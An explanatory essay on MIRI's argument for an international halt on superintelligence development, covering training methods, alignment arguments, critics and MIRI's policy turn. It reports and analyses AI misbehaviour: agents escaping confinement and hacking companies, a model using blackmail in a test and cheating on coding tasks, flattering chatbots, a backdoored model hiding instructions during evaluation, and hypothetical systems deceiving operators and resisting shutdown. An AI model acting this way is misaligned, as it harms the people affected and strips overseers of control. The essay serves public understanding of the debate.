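# MIRI's case for an international halt on frontier AI development

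## MIRI and the terms of the debate

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that wants governments to stop the development of artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. No such system exists yet, but several leading AI companies are trying to build one. MIRI spent about twenty years researching how to build ASI safely. Since 2023 it has prioritized an international agreement to halt ASI development over its own research.

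MIRI wants a halt because it expects human extinction if researchers build artificial superintelligence with anything like today's understanding and methods (*The Problem*, 2024). Many experts put the chance much lower, at around 10%. The case for the draft treaty that MIRI published in November 2025 doesn't depend on MIRI's higher estimate. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which contains the treaty's text, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction is far beyond what governments accept from, say, nuclear power. They also cite a 2023 survey of researchers from the top AI conferences, in which 38% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome if AI comes to outperform humans at every task.

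### Who speaks for MIRI

Three people set MIRI's public line. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the organisation and has been its best-known writer since. Nate Soares, now its president, ran it until 2023, when Malo Bourgon moved from chief operating officer to chief executive. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which brought the argument to a general audience. Soares and Bourgon do much of the speaking. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) highlights Soares's appearance at a CNBC summit for chief executives and Bourgon's on Fox News.

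When MIRI announced its change of leadership in 2023, the three disagreed about which technical research was promising, and the board gave each of them a separate budget to fund the research they favored. In the same announcement, MIRI named Yudkowsky chair of the board, on the grounds that his views already carried a lot of weight in strategy.

A fourth voice, the Technical Governance Team, does the treaty work. According to the group's *Team* page, Lisa Thiergart founded it in February 2024. She has since left. Aaron Scher, David Abecassis, Peter Barnett and Brian Abeyta wrote the 2025 draft ("the Agreement"), which is more guarded than the book. They concede that a halt would give up useful AI capabilities, surrender the American lead and open some routes to authoritarian abuse, but argue that racing ahead is worse. MIRI is tiny compared with the companies it wants to stop. In spring 2026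 its organisation-wide *Team* page listed 26 people, about ten of them in communications, writing or outreach.

### From speeding AI up to making it safe

Yudkowsky founded MIRI with Brian and Sabine Atkins as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, on 27 July 2000 according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. It originally aimed to reach smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, on the assumption that a more intelligent mind would also be more moral. Within about three years Yudkowsky had dropped that assumption, and the institute turned to what researchers now call alignment, which means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its makers or humanity want, including in situations its training did not cover. Hardly anyone else was working on this, so from about 2006 to 2012 MIRI mostly tried to create a field. Yudkowsky wrote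 the long series of essays on reasoning and AI that the community blog LessWrong grew out of, and the institute co-founded an annual conference, the Singularity Summit.

The institute took its present name in 2013 and concentrated on agent foundations, the mathematics of how a reasoning system should work. In standard theory, an agent stands outside its environment, like a player at a chessboard. But a real AI is part of the world it reasons about, so it has to reason about itself, and it is too small to hold a complete model of that world. MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) describes this problem, embedded agency, as a main priority since the institute's first research agenda in 2014. MIRI's work in this period included logical induction, a way of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted.

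MIRI wanted such results to clarify concepts like "optimisation" and "goal" enough that later engineers could think about them without talking nonsense, a process it called deconfusion. It did not expect the results to yield a safe AI directly. Yudkowsky compared the situation to that of a civilisation trying to land on the Moon before it has calculus or Newtonian mechanics.

Human-level AI then began to seem closer. AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, had beaten the world's best Go players using fairly general methods and a lot of computing power. MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* took this as a sign that fewer conceptual breakthroughs stood between existing programs and human-level AI. The staff's pooled estimate was still a medium-to-high probability that nobody would have built it by 2035.

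MIRI responded with a second research programme that involved much more engineering, and MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018) describes a year of new infrastructure and recruitment. In the boldest part of the programme, researchers looked for a replacement for gradient descent, the procedure used to train all of today's leading models. They hoped to make capable systems whose inner workings people could follow from the start. They kept most results private, partly for fear of speeding up AI in general. MIRI's budget was $1.75 million in 2016, and it spent more than $7.4 million in 2020. Soares wrote in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) that the project had "largely failed".

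### How developers train a frontier model

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. At the core of each is a neural network, which is a very long list of numbers (the weights) plus fixed arithmetic that turns an input, such as a stretch of text, into an output. Nobody chooses the weights by hand. They start out random. A training program feeds in some text, lets the network guess what comes next, and measures the error. For every weight it then calculates whether a slightly higher or lower value would have made the error smaller, and nudges the weight that way. If *w* stands for all the weights together and *L(w)* for the error, each step replaces *w* with

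*w* − η∇*L(w)*

where ∇*L(w)* points in the direction in which the error grows fastest and η is a small step size. This is gradient descent. Developers repeat the step across trillions of fragments of text.

In the next stage, post-training, the model attempts tasks such as programming problems, the developers or another program score the attempts, and further adjustments make high-scoring behaviour more common. *AI Safety Report 2026*, a heise online article on a large international expert review, reports that recent improvements have come increasingly from this stage.

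The product is a file of hundreds of billions to trillions of weights. Engineers can copy it, run it and test it, but they cannot read it the way they read ordinary code, which matters a good deal to MIRI's argument. When conventional software misbehaves, a programmer can look for the faulty line, but a neural network has no such line. Scher and colleagues grant that researchers can sometimes identify features in the weights that go with particular inputs or outputs. They write that nobody can yet say with any certainty why a model made a given choice, or how it would act in circumstances unlike its training. Running a finished model, called inference, does not change its weights, so a halt could stop new training while people went on using existing models.

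Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in a training run, measured in FLOP (one FLOP is one operation). A common rule of thumb allows six operations per weight for each fragment of text. A network with a trillion weights, all of them active, that trains on 15 trillion fragments would need about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. OpenAI's GPT-4 was the first model above 10²⁵, and by 2025 there were about 30, according to an estimate in MIRI's *Summary* (2026). Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* reports that the largest runs of 2025 probably passed 10²⁶. An Nvidia H100, the usual yardstick for AI chips, performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision common in training. At full speed, one H100 would need more than 3,000 years for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, and 20,000 would need about two months. Runs on that scale require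 big, expensive buildings full of specialised hardware, which governments can find and inspect.

Better algorithms and data also get more capability out of the same amount of computation. Suppose, for illustration, that improved methods halved the compute needed for a given level of ability every year, though the real rate is uncertain. After five years, a developer under a fixed compute cap could train a model that would have needed 32 times as much computation at the outset. The Agreement covers both chips and research because a limit on chips alone would become less effective each year, while a limit on research alone would still let developers run existing methods on ever larger clusters.

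### AI at the end of 2026

The leading models now work as agents, carrying out long tasks with software tools instead of answering one question at a time. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, trace the rise of agents to 2025, when products such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex became able to automate programming tasks that had taken people hours. By March 2026 Anthropic had a model, Mythos, that could hack at the level of a nation state, and in April the company set up Project Glasswing to head off the security crisis it foresaw. In May, agents inside OpenAI broke out of their confinement and reached the internet. In July they hacked into other companies, and in a similar incident Anthropic's agents tricked people. The three authors are campaigners, but they cite published accounts of the OpenAI incidents from OpenAI itself,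 Hugging Face (a platform for sharing AI models, and one of the victims) and the independent evaluator METR. None of these systems is an ASI, but they make it harder to treat loss of control as a purely theoretical worry.

MIRI expects the transition to ASI to be short once it begins. It would not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would be moderately surprised if such AI were still two decades away. It also does not think progress would stop at the human level. Go programs went from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest within about a year. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and a developer who wants ten times the computing power can sometimes just connect ten times as many chips. The Go example is a weaker argument than the hardware, because a Go program can play itself millions of times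 and learn immediately who won, while most human work has no such clear score. The hardware argument applies more broadly, since a machine that matched the best scientists at every task would presumably still have a speed advantage over them.

Scher and colleagues think artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system at human level in every cognitive domain, would probably arrive before ASI. If it could do AI research, it might produce a far stronger successor within months or a few years. They therefore want development to halt before anyone builds an AGI able to automate that research, well short of ASI.

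### What counts as a halt

Here, a halt means an enforced worldwide stop to raising the capabilities of general AI, with existing systems left in use. MIRI sometimes uses broader language, as on its introductory page, where it calls for the world to "stop AI development altogether" until someone has solved alignment. The Agreement is narrower. It would restrict large training runs and research that leads toward ASI, but expressly permit specialised uses such as medical diagnosis and industrial automation.

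A voluntary pause by one company differs from an international halt, and in November 2026 people who worry about AI risk were arguing about it in public. The blogger Scott Alexander had criticised a strategy nicknamed SURA, "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, replied with what he considered the good version. One leading company announces that it has stopped its capability research, as the company defines it, moves the staff to alignment and product work, and resumes training if nobody else follows. Such a pause binds no rival, the company can end it at any time, and it is mainly useful for persuading others. People can support both a unilateral pause and an international halt. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, defends unilateral stopping and notes that Alexander, too, still supports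 advocacy for a global pause.

MIRI wants every country to join its treaty because it thinks partial halts would gain very little time. It estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did not enforce the halt on the rest of the world, the next developer would likely catch up in a couple of years. These are rough estimates of the time needed to reach the present frontier, and MIRI says it is unclear how much further away ASI is. But the general argument seems right, and a single company that paused while it had rivals in its own country would presumably gain less than six months.

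Ordinary regulation also differs from a halt in that it lets development continue under set conditions. Licensing works for aircraft because engineers know how to build a safe aircraft and inspectors know how to recognise one. Scher and colleagues reject licensing for ASI because, they argue, nobody knows how to align such a system, regulators included, so there is no standard for an applicant to meet. They admit that bans are usually a poor way to handle dangerous technologies but claim that ASI is an exception. A defender of licensing could answer that the regulator should refuse every application until a standard exists, but that would amount to a halt, and it would apply only within the regulator's own country.

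If a standard did emerge, it might take the form of a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a given system is safe enough for a given step. Engineers already write them for nuclear plants and railways. Whoever wants to go ahead must make this argument, and failing to find danger does not suffice. An argument that justifies letting a company's own staff use a model may be far too weak to justify releasing it to the public, and it does not carry over to next year's model.

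Anyone who proposes a halt on these terms has three questions to answer. The first is why the world should stop rather than carry on and try to make the systems safe along the way. The second is what the time is for. The Agreement says the delay could last decades, and it would achieve little if people were no better able to build ASI safely at the end of it. The third is how the halt ends. The Agreement is meant to hold until developers can build ASI safely, and someone would have to judge when they can, and on what evidence.

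## Why MIRI expects alignment research to come too late

MIRI wants the world to halt frontier AI development, rather than try to make AI safe as it goes along, because it does not expect alignment research to succeed in time. It expects this partly because of its own record. The project that Soares wrote off in December 2020, a search for capable AI that did not depend on gradient descent, was the one that had most excited MIRI's leaders. In that update, MIRI quotes Soares as unsure whether the team had carried out the project badly, the theory was flawed, or the problem was simply too hard. He did think the work was going too slowly. Alignment research had to succeed before AGI arrived, so a project that could not do so should make way for one that might. MIRI had no replacement ready, and its leaders remained pessimistic about most of the approaches popular elsewhere. On 1 April 2022,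 Yudkowsky announced that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". The post was ostensibly an April Fool's joke, but Kraus (2025) recounts in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that it opened by saying humanity was obviously not going to solve alignment.

One failed project says little about everyone else's, especially when its leader can't tell why it failed. MIRI's general argument doesn't rest on it. Yudkowsky set that argument out in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of 43 points, and MIRI's essay *The Problem* and the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* cover much of the same ground. It has four main premises:

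1. Training selects for behaviour. Developers can't choose the goals behind that behaviour, or check what they are.
2. As a system becomes much more capable, its abilities will extend to new situations further than its good behaviour does.
3. Once a system is able to take over the world, nobody can correct its first serious failure.
4. Most alignment research does not address these difficulties.

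MIRI concludes that an ASI built with anything like present methods would almost certainly have goals that nobody intended. Its research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively. Yudkowsky would settle for a powerful AGI with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, but he thinks the field is not on course to achieve even that.

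### Why the wrong goals would be fatal

All four premises concern the difficulty of getting goals right, so the argument also needs a reason why wrong goals would kill people. MIRI uses the leading chess program, Stockfish, as an illustration. Stockfish captures pieces because that helps it win, not out of any feeling about its opponent, and if the opponent blocks one plan, it finds another. MIRI thinks that any system able to complete long, complicated tasks in the real world will need the same persistence. A person who tries to switch such a system off or change its goal is an obstacle, because the system is more likely to achieve almost any goal if it keeps running with that goal intact. More resources and control also help with almost any goal, and people could die as a side effect of the system's pursuit of them. MIRI suggests that machinery that copies itself exponentially might give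 off enough heat and waste to make the Earth uninhabitable within months.

Some critics answer that an ASI would find it worthwhile to trade with humans, because economic theory shows that even a party that is better at everything can gain by trading with a weaker one. MIRI replies that this argument fails when the stronger party gains more by replacing the weaker one, as happened with horses after the invention of the car.

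The philosopher William MacAskill raised a different objection in a review of the book posted on X, arguing that a misaligned AI might still be safe to live with if it disliked risk and kept its promises. Rob Bensinger of MIRI responded in *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that dislike of risk protects humans only while a takeover is the risky choice, and that leaving humans in charge is also risky for an AI because they might build a rival. Bensinger's reply seems right for a system far stronger than its makers. MacAskill's idea looks more promising for one only slightly stronger, but developers would first have to instil the right attitude to risk, and MIRI doubts that they can instil anything so specific.

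### Behaviour and the goals behind it

In post-training, developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the scores come from people who rate the model's answers. The ratings can only reflect what people see. Suppose one version of a model tries to be honest, while another tries to get high ratings and has learned that honest answers usually get them. On every question where the two motives lead to the same answer, training can't distinguish between them. In mathematical terms, the training error *L(w)* depends on the weights *w* only through the outputs they produce on the training cases *D*. If two sets of weights, *w*₁ and *w*₂, produce identical outputs on all of *D*, then

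*L(w*₁*)* = *L(w*₂*)*

even if the two models would act very differently elsewhere. Which one emerges depends on features of the training procedure that nobody selected for the purpose.

Researchers divide the alignment problem into outer alignment, which means choosing the right goal for a system, and inner alignment, which means getting the system to have that goal. MIRI regards inner alignment as more basic, and its favourite example is human evolution. Natural selection "trained" our ancestors on one criterion, how many copies of their genes they left behind. They ended up with hunger, lust and a taste for sugar and fat, which served that criterion well enough at the time. Their descendants invented contraception and junk food, which let people satisfy those desires without leaving more copies of their genes.

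In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) dispute the analogy between natural selection and gradient descent. The three co-founded the AI company Mechanize, and they write that critics expect its work to destroy the world. They point out that natural selection can act only on the genome, which holds far less information than a brain and nothing that an animal learns during its life, whereas gradient descent adjusts every weight in the network directly. They think gradient descent is more like the way a person learns, and that upbringing often has predictable results. For example, someone who grows up in a culture that condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too.

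Bensinger responds that evolution only illustrates a point that has other support. He argues that training for success tends to produce a jumble of internal drives that happen to balance out in training, and that developers' fixes suppress the symptoms. In his example, a model stays within its limits until the user switches to Portuguese.

Barnett and his co-authors have the stronger argument about evolution. Evolution had so little control over the brain that we can learn little from it about training, which can alter every connection in a network. But being able to change every weight doesn't give developers control over a model's goals while nobody knows which weights produce which goals. The example of the lender also involves a situation that the person's upbringing covered, so it is weaker evidence of what someone would do with powers that no teacher had imagined.

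The critics also deny that present systems look alien. In online material for the book, Yudkowsky and Soares list cases such as a Claude model that used blackmail in a test, another that regularly cheated on coding tasks, and chatbots that flattered users or reinforced their delusions. Barnett and colleagues reply that such behaviour is rare and recognisably human. Collier's review of the book for *Asterisk*, *More Was Possible* (2025), adds that developers train these models on human writing, which carries human values and ways of thinking. She notes that ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users and was extremely rarely openly hostile.

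Yudkowsky and Soares don't find that friendliness reassuring, because developers trained the models repeatedly until they produced it. Barnett and his co-authors say the same reasoning would lead us to suspect that a colleague who brings in home-made biscuits has poisoned them. The comparison is not quite fair, since we trust colleagues partly because we know a great deal about what human beings are like inside, and we know much less about neural networks. Still, good conduct in millions of varied conversations is some evidence of good motives, and MIRI gives it very little weight. Human-like motives would also be only limited reassurance in an ASI, since many humans have abused far less power.

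If researchers could read a model's goals from its weights, they could reject models with bad goals, but for now developers can check goals only in part. MIRI grants that mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to read them, has made some real progress, but quotes Leo Gao of OpenAI, who in 2024 thought it accurate to say that researchers don't understand how neural networks work. MIRI also doesn't expect researchers to find a separate part of the network that causes power-seeking, because what looks like power-seeking in one setting is useful persistence in another. Yudkowsky warned in 2022 that training a model against a detector of bad thoughts will partly reduce those thoughts and partly make them harder to detect.

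### The sharp left turn

MIRI doubts that good behaviour would last even if training produced it in every situation that developers tested. Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), calls the moment of failure the "sharp left turn". He imagines a company, OpenMind, that trains AI systems in games and simulations. The systems follow instructions in plain English, let designated people remove them from a game, and answer moral questions correctly. The staff conclude that alignment was easy. Then one system becomes general enough to master fields such as physics and bioengineering without specific training in them. Its skills carry over to these fields without its cooperative habits, and it starts to avoid shutdown and to deceive its operators when that is useful.

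Soares expects an AI's skills to carry over to new situations more reliably than its good behaviour. A system with false beliefs makes bad predictions whatever its goal is, and training corrects them. Training on thousands of different tasks therefore pushes the system toward the same general skills of accurate thinking and planning. Soares compares capability to a well that systems slide into whatever their goals are. Training doesn't correct goals in the same way, because it can't expose a goal that leads to the right behaviour in training and to disaster elsewhere.

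Yudkowsky thinks the slide also damages safeguards. A system that reasons well will notice that being shut down would interfere with almost any goal, so a trained willingness to accept shutdown conflicts with everything else it has learned. He compares this to taking a system that has mastered arithmetic and teaching it, as a special case, that 222 + 222 = 555. The lesson might hold on the training examples but would probably fail on unfamiliar sums.

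None of this requires an AI to rewrite its own code. Soares has in mind the kind of general intelligence that humans have and chimpanzees lack. Humans went from stone tools to Moon landings without evolving a specific ability to build rockets.

A commenter on Soares's essay asked why AI systems should become skilled at science at the same time as they start pursuing goals with determination. Both may draw on the same underlying structure, but that doesn't mean they will appear together. Someone who knew before the industrial revolution that matter and energy are equivalent might have wrongly predicted that a civilisation with vast amounts of energy would soon create vast amounts of matter. Making even a little matter takes an enormous amount of energy. If AI systems become superhuman scientists well before they start to resist correction, people could use them to work on alignment in the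 meantime. Soares shows why the two might be linked, but doesn't estimate how far apart they would appear.

Others think alignment might generalise further than capabilities. Steven Byrnes sets out both cases in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*. He traces part of the disagreement to assumptions about autonomy, since Soares's story is more plausible for a system that learns mostly on its own than for one whose human supervisors keep correcting it. Byrnes ends up mostly pessimistic.

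Chatbots offer some evidence that trained good behaviour extends beyond the situations in the training data. Barnett and colleagues point out that millions of people use chatbots every day in situations that never appeared in that data, and that developers often give the chatbots new tools and abilities. People rarely, if ever, catch them plotting to kill everyone. However, the three published their essay in November 2025, before OpenAI's agents broke into other companies. Those break-ins suggest that good conduct in conversation may not carry over to agents with more freedom.

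None of this settles how an ASI would behave. Soares's argument is about a large rise in ability, and he expects systems to do better and better on measures of alignment before that rise, which he thinks will create a false sense of security. He wrote in 2022 that he would not count correct answers to moral questions as evidence against his view. Good conduct in real use is somewhat stronger evidence, but he would say that all of it comes from before the rise, when systems are still safe.

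Barnett and colleagues call a theory that makes predictions only about future superintelligent systems "functionally unfalsifiable". Soares partly concedes this, admitting that sceptics are likely to stay sceptical until it is too late, and he calls this property of his theory inconvenient. He names things that could change his mind, such as a real technical understanding of intelligence, or systems that pass certain capability thresholds without a sharp left turn. But he doesn't specify the thresholds, and expects to know them when he sees them. A theory that is hard to test can still be true, but if the decisive evidence can't arrive until late, confidence above 90% has to rest on the theory alone, which has gaps such as the one about timing.

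### A failure that nobody can correct

Engineers usually make a technology safe by using it, watching it go wrong and fixing it. Yudkowsky thinks most of the danger from AI arises because that method stops working at some point. He writes that if people could try again after every catastrophe, they would know within a hundred years which ideas worked. In their book, he and Soares describe a gap between "before", when an AI is too weak to kill everyone, and "after", when it is strong enough to do so. Engineers can only test their methods before the gap, but those methods have to work on the first try after it.

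Tests on weak systems might mislead for two reasons. First, an AI with no real chance of taking over is in a different position from one that has such a chance, so watching one may reveal little about the other. MIRI compares this to judging whether a candidate would abuse great power by watching them play a board game while they know they have an audience. Second, some problems may not appear until late. Yudkowsky's example is an AI that deliberately looks aligned to fool its programmers. He reasons that if this problem appears about halfway through the sequence of problems, half of them will appear only after it.

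His midpoint is a guess. MIRI cites a January 2024 experiment in which Anthropic trained a model with secret instructions, and the model kept them secret during evaluation and reasoned incompetently about when to lie. MIRI treats this as a warning, but the experiment also meant researchers could study deception in a system too weak to do much harm.

Critics mainly reply that the period between "before" and "after" may be long and provide useful experience. Barnett and colleagues give the example of Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but which couldn't conquer the world either. They expect AI to pass through a similar stage, in which people can notice problems and correct them, and they credit this process with making chatbots more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5. Collier thinks the "one shot" claim makes sense only if AI leaps quickly from subhuman to superhuman, and complains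 that the book has just two sentences on why it would. Yudkowsky once predicted that AI would spend almost no time between the level of a village idiot and that of Einstein, but it has already spent years there.

MacAskill proposes that humans first align an AI slightly less capable than themselves, then use it to help align a slightly more capable one, and so on.

Max Harms of MIRI answers Collier in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025). He denies that the argument needs a sudden leap, and points out that the AIs in the book's takeover story can't improve themselves much until humanity has lost control. He compares ASI to an asteroid on course for Earth that astronomers have only just detected. Earlier space missions would be relevant to deflecting it, but there would still be only one attempt. In Bensinger's similar comparison, a ruler gives his general one new soldier a day. At some point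 the army is big enough for a coup, and the general's loyalty when he was weak is poor evidence of what he will do then.

Bensinger also doubts that progress will stay smooth. In 2018, Paul Christiano, the researcher who did most to popularise the view that takeoff would be gradual, still gave a rapid takeoff a 30% chance. In 2022 he said he might raise that to 50% if he lost a bet with Yudkowsky about AI and mathematics, which he later did.

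Harms and Bensinger are right that slow progress doesn't remove the last, untested step, but they don't show that the step must be large. A general with 9,999 soldiers has almost the same options as one with 10,000, so his good conduct on the day before the last recruit arrives would be strong evidence of loyalty, unless he has been biding his time. The danger of the first try therefore depends heavily on whether anyone can tell if he is, which is again the problem of reading goals from behaviour. Having only one attempt would be much less frightening if we could reliably inspect an AI's goals. Engineers do sometimes succeed on the first try. MIRI mentions the designers of space probes, who plan carefully so that they need few tests. But those designers can rely on well-tested physics, and MIRI thinks nobody has a comparable theory of intelligence.

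The security incidents of 2026 are roughly consistent with both sides' expectations. When OpenAI's agents escaped their confinement and broke into other companies, people found out, studied what had happened and tightened their controls, much as Barnett and his co-authors would expect. But the events also fit fairly well with what Bensinger had written the year before, that AI companies run into every mishap the technology permits, apply a superficial patch and rush on to the next. The incidents leave open whether patches will still work when a mishap is too big to survive.

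Harms and Bensinger both say that MIRI considers present alignment work insufficient rather than irrelevant. MacAskill asked in reply how anyone can be so sure of that, given that future work could include help from near-human AIs and extra time gained through control measures. MIRI has reasons to doubt that such work will be enough, but no calculation that would justify near-certainty.

### Research that misses the point

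Soares despairs because almost nobody seems to be working on the hard parts of alignment. He believes humanity could solve a problem of this size if it tried. Many people assume he is pessimistic because he thinks alignment is extraordinarily difficult on a technical level, which he calls "flatly false". In a follow-up post, he reviewed a range of current research proposals and argued that they neglect the sharp left turn, while picking out some he found promising.

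Yudkowsky argues that incentives lead researchers to choose problems on which they can appear to succeed and publish, so the field makes little real progress and could not recognise it if it occurred. He expects another billion dollars to produce mostly noise. MIRI has the same doubt about a government crash programme, because whoever ran it would need to pick out the few people able to spot a fatal flaw, from a crowd with strong incentives to oversell their own ideas. MIRI also points to OpenAI, which announced a team for aligning superintelligence in July 2023 and admitted that existing methods would not scale to it. Ten months later OpenAI disbanded the team after a wave of resignations, and the team's former leader, Jan Leike, complained that the company had left it badly short of resources.

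This premise is the hardest to check from outside, because it relies on MIRI's judgement about which problems are central. That judgement has been wrong before. Yudkowsky was sceptical of neural networks for years, and Collier notes that he has since admitted this was a mistake. MIRI's alternative to neural networks failed for reasons that Soares could not identify. Harms, also at MIRI, is less dismissive of alignment research than Yudkowsky. He does technical alignment research himself, thinks highly of others in the field and wants more people to join.

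Bensinger expects that if companies keep racing, AI systems will make roughly no progress on alignment, though many researchers hope these systems will soon do the research themselves.

### Too hard, or only too slow

MIRI believes that alignment is very hard and that nobody will solve it before somebody builds ASI. These are separate claims, though they are easy to confuse.

Yudkowsky expects alignment to have simple, robust solutions, but he expects superintelligence to arrive before people find them. He writes that if we had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, we could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. His example of a simple solution that took a long time to find comes from neural networks. For decades, most networks passed signals through the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that makes networks with many layers difficult to train. The replacement that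 worked much better was max(*x*, 0), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. This function is easy to understand, yet the field took decades to discover it and adopt it widely. MIRI thinks the search for alignment solutions could easily take several generations.

Let *A* be the number of years until researchers know how to align an ASI, and *B* the number until somebody builds one. The first claim is that *A* is large, and the second is that *A* > *B*. The danger depends on the second claim, since even an *A* of ten years would be fatal if *B* were five, whereas 40 years would be no disaster if *B* were 60. A halt would increase *B*. It would not directly reduce *A*, and might increase it, because researchers would have no new and stronger systems to study.

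People can accept some of this argument without sharing MIRI's confidence. Collier reports that Scott Alexander recommends the book to general readers, although he is much less certain of its main premise. Buck Shlegeris, in *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, considers the first two parts the best introduction to the risk for a general audience, but he thinks the book skips crucial counterarguments and is not persuaded by its thesis. MacAskill suggests a range of 1% to 40% for the risk of an AI takeover, and has put his own estimate between 1% and 10%. He would rather pursue many smaller technical and political measures at once, including ways to slow AI development at the critical stage. Bensinger answers that nobody would put their family on a plane with a one-in-ten chance of crashing if they could avoid it. The evidence so far fits the sceptics' wide range better than MIRI's figure, but the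 upper part of that range is still an extraordinary risk to take.

A halt would still leave humanity with only one try at aligning ASI. Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that humanity would be in grave danger if it had a strict time limit but unlimited retries, and also if it had unlimited time but only one try. A halt that worked perfectly would remove only the time limit. It also would not by itself improve the research. If Yudkowsky is right that the field can't tell real progress from apparent progress, thirty more years could just produce more unconvincing papers. To make ASI safe, people would have to use the time to develop an understanding of intelligence, which they now lack, that is good enough to give a first attempt a high chance of success.

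## Why MIRI turned to governments in 2023, and what has happened since

Only governments could enforce a worldwide halt, and until 2023 MIRI had little hope that they would. MIRI thought an international agreement would be so hard to pass and enforce that alignment research, though slow, offered a better chance. In January 2024, Malo Bourgon, MIRI's new chief executive, explained in its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that MIRI had changed its mind because it had become more pessimistic about a technical solution and somewhat more hopeful about politics.

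MIRI's hope for a technical solution had been fading since 2020. It spent 2021 and 2022 looking for something better than its failed research programme, but found nothing it wanted to prioritise. Then OpenAI released GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, and GPT-4. Both were more impressive than some people at MIRI had expected, and they made it more plausible that developers could reach a world-destroying AGI with few or no new algorithmic ideas. In autumn 2023, MIRI polled most of its researchers on when AGI would arrive. The median answer was nine years and the mean was 14.6, pulled up by one answer of 52. In 2017, staff had thought a longer wait fairly likely.

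The public's reaction was better than MIRI had expected. Yudkowsky gave an interview to the podcast Bankless in February 2023, and in March he published an article in TIME that was the most visited page on the magazine's site for a week. MIRI thought many non-specialists who were new to the argument responded quite reasonably. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, began to warn about AI in public. The chief executives of DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI signed a one-sentence statement that called on the world to take the danger of extinction from AI as seriously as pandemics and nuclear war. Bourgon attended one of the US Senate's AI Insight Forums that year. Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, opened it by asking everyone for their probability that AI would lead to doomsday, while senators and their staff took notes.

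This was good evidence that powerful people would listen, but much weaker evidence that they would act. The one-sentence statement committed nobody to stop anything, and three of its most prominent signatories ran the companies building the technology. Bourgon claimed only "a glimmer of hope". MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) says MIRI had become more hopeful about an intergovernmental agreement "relatively speaking".

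### A ranking of long shots

Bourgon wrote that policy efforts "seem very unlikely to save us", but that "all other plans we know of seem even less likely to succeed".

One way to make sense of this ranking is as a product. A plan helps only if people adopt it and it then works, so

*P*(success) = *P*(adopted) × *P*(works if adopted)

MIRI gave no figures for either factor, so the numbers here are only illustrative. If governments have a 5% chance of agreeing to a halt, and an agreed halt has a 50% chance of ending well, the halt has a 2.5% chance of success. If developers are 80% likely to use the best alignment methods available, but those methods have a 1% chance of working on an ASI, alignment has a 0.8% chance of success. Under these assumptions, the halt is about three times as likely to succeed, though it still has a 97.5% chance of failing.

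A ranking like this can help an organisation decide where to put its effort, but it does not show that the top plan is good, and it is sensitive to the inputs. If the alignment methods had a 5% chance of working instead of 1%, that plan would score 4% and come first. MacAskill, who is much less worried than MIRI, would presumably put that chance far above 5%.

MIRI's side has more or less admitted that its political strategy depends on its technical pessimism, so any doubt about the pessimism also applies to the strategy. In the discussion under the update, one reader worried that MIRI would lose credibility if alignment research appeared to make progress over the next few years, whether or not the progress was real. Someone answering for MIRI was comfortable relying on the premise that nobody would solve alignment in time, but would be "much less gung-ho about government intervention" without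 it.

The product also doesn't reflect that the two plans are only partly rivals. A halt would give alignment researchers more time, and political work could help later even if it failed at first. Bourgon argued that even if policymakers were not yet ready to stop large training runs, MIRI could help set precedents and lay groundwork. Others could build on that work if a major but survivable AI disaster later alarmed governments.

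### From a moratorium to an off switch

Yudkowsky's TIME article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, appeared shortly after an open letter called for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. He asked for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on new large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. He also wanted an enforceable international agreement, and wrote that states should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. The strategy update presents such a moratorium as the minimum needed to keep the world from destroying itself.

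If governments will not agree to a halt, MIRI wants them to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to stop a dangerous project, or the whole field, if they later decide they must. They would need to know where the advanced chips are and what people are using them for, have the authority to order a shutdown, and be able to check that other countries had complied. MIRI thinks this could take years to set up, which is its main reason for wanting governments to start before anyone has agreed on a halt.

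A government can support an off switch without believing that AI will probably kill everyone, because the same monitoring would help against terrorism and other misuse. MIRI thinks few people would dispute that the world should have the ability to stop a technology that might cause a catastrophe. Building that ability would be controversial, however, because companies and states would have to accept inspections now for a decision that may never come. The switch would also be useless if leaders waited too long to use it. MIRI's public position is less flexible than this fallback. In its *2024 Communications Strategy*, MIRI gives its objective as convincing major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide, and says it believes nothing less will prevent disaster.

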